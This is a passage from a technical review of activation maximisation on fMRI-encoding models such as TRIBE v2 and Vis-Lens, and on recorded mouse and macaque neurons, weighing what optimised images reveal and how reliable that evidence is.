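If a generator trained on photographs produces a face for a face-selective region, the face may come partly from the generator. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, therefore searched for images without using a generator. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. No person saw the images, so the results apply only to the model.

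For each of seven regions, they maximised

$$\bar y_{\text{target}} - \bar y_{\text{rest}} - \lambda \|S\|^2.$$

The first two terms are the average predicted responses inside and outside the region, and $S$ is the list of frequencies that make up the image. The second term is included because predictions for different regions rise and fall together, so a search on the first term alone tends to excite many regions at once. The search was also limited to greyscale and to the frequencies of a 64 by 64 image. These constraints were designed by hand, although they contain no information about faces.

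All five images for the fusiform face area had features such as eyes, noses and jaws. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organised. Images for an area that responds to motion had radial or diagonal streaks, like a long-exposure photograph, although the search could produce only still pictures. Images for the region that responds to places had parallel lines that Bladon and Bent did not consider recognisable as scenes. The settings were the same for every region, so the differences must come from the model.

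The face result is encouraging, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing which region each was for. The comparisons of settings they report are for the face region, so that region may have benefited most from the tuning. They also disclose that they replaced one of the five face images in their figure with the clearest face the method had produced. In colour, the search reached almost the same predicted response (0.343 against 0.339), but fine adversarial-looking texture covered the face.

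The images were not always selective even within the model. TRIBE v2 predicted that the image for V2 would excite V1 slightly more than V2, and that the image for V3 would excite V4 more than V3. It also predicted a response about four times as strong to the optimised face as to a photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080). That comparison used a single photograph. Only a scanner could show whether a real brain responds the same way.

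### A landscape of preferred images

Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, put the learned prior back to get realistic pictures. Their method, Vis-Lens, uses fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. A network compresses each photograph's CLIP representation into a shorter code. During training, codes for photographs that raised a region's activity are drawn towards one centre and codes for those that lowered it towards another. If $\mu$ is one entry of a code, $m$ its centre and $r$ the region's response, the main part of the penalty is approximately

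$$\frac{r^2 (\mu - m)^2}{2\lambda^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. A photograph with a response of 2 is thus pulled four times as hard as one with a response of 1, and weak, noisy responses have little influence. To make a preferred image, the software moves a photograph's code towards the positive centre, converts it back into a CLIP representation and has a diffusion model draw the result. This takes no search for each image.

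Zhao and Wang compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves forwards along a single direction in CLIP's representation to raise a region's activity and backwards to lower it. When used to lower activity, Vis-Lens reduced the predicted response in all seven regions tested, but BrainACTIV increased it in four. This supports having separate centres, because the opposite of what excites a region doesn't necessarily suppress it. When used to raise activity, Vis-Lens did better in three less-studied regions, and BrainACTIV in the two face regions and the body region.

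These results are all predictions. The model that judged the images is more independent because it used features from a network other than CLIP. However, the researchers describe their study as entirely computational and leave tests on people for later.

### From neurons back to artificial units

The recordings from mice and macaques are the best evidence that activation maximisation can reveal more than the quirks of the network it searches. The generated images activated neurons more strongly than Gabor patterns, the stimuli that decades of research had suggested, even though the software could not search those neurons directly.

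The generated images excited the neurons more than the linear model's images did, but they were worse at predicting responses to new photographs when Walker and Sinz used each image as a linear filter. A stronger response therefore doesn't make an image a better summary of the neuron. This fits the result of Geirhos and colleagues that the input that produces the highest activation doesn't determine the response to other inputs.

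A single image can also fail to show the variety of images that a neuron responds to. Walker and Sinz found that searches from different starting points gave nearly the same image for each neuron. They took this as a sign that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances, which are changes to an image that leave the response unchanged. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes later loops that were designed to look for invariances in V1 and found them. Neurons that received signals tended to have more invariances than the neurons that sent them. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These may share some feature that people don't notice, or the neuron may resemble a polysemantic unit.

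Success with neurons is also weak evidence of what regularisers hide in an artificial network. In the loop, the model only stands in for the neuron, so a noisy pattern that excites the model but not the neuron is an error, and a regulariser that removes it improves the result. When researchers study the artificial unit itself, its response to the same pattern is part of what they want to learn, and removing the pattern hides that response.
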